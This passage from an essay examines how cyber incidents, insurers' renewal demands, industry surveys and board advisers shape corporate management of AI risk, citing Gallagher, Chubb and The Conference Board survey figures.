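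Companies can respond much faster to incidents than to laws. In *‘Nobody’s Ready’*, Holmes describes how the chief executive of the software startup Atomicwork told about 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security after several cybersecurity incidents in 48 hours. The article's headline calls the wider response to bugs found by AI a "spending spree". The risk of being hacked fits easily into a risk register because a company can buy a remedy and see its own losses fall, neither of which is possible with a distant catastrophe.

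The main surveys of company practice were done too early to show whether the summer's incidents had the same effect. McKinsey finished collecting answers in January, and The Conference Board published its results in April. The next editions will be more informative, particularly if they include questions about limits on agents and demands on suppliers.

Insurers may have more influence on how companies manage AI risk as policies come up for renewal. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 35 percent of respondents expected exclusions for AI and 31 percent expected insurers to look for robust AI governance at renewal. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* already advises customers to document their governance and check their suppliers before renewing. An analyst at the risk-modeling firm CyberCube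 told Cybersecurity Dive that cyber insurers can impose restrictions on companies with weak security, while well-prepared companies get better terms. Insurers have seen too few claims involving AI agents to price that risk as confidently as cyber risk.

Commentary's influence on companies is the hardest to establish. No published study appears to have traced what managers read about AI risk to what their companies then did. Executives and business writers both rank cybersecurity, privacy and legal trouble near the top of their concerns, and both give little attention to catastrophe. Managers may have learned these priorities from commentary, but writers may equally have learned them from managers, or both may be responding to the same laws and accidents.

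Commentary could plausibly influence companies through the people who advise their boards. Nearly half of the companies in The Conference Board's survey said their boards learn about AI from briefings by managers or experts, and 42 percent said they use outside advisers. Directors who know little about a subject depend heavily on whoever explains it to them. A researcher could measure the effect of Acrisure's advice by comparing customers whose brokers raised AI governance before renewal with similar customers whose brokers didn't, to see which of them restricted their AI agents over the following year.
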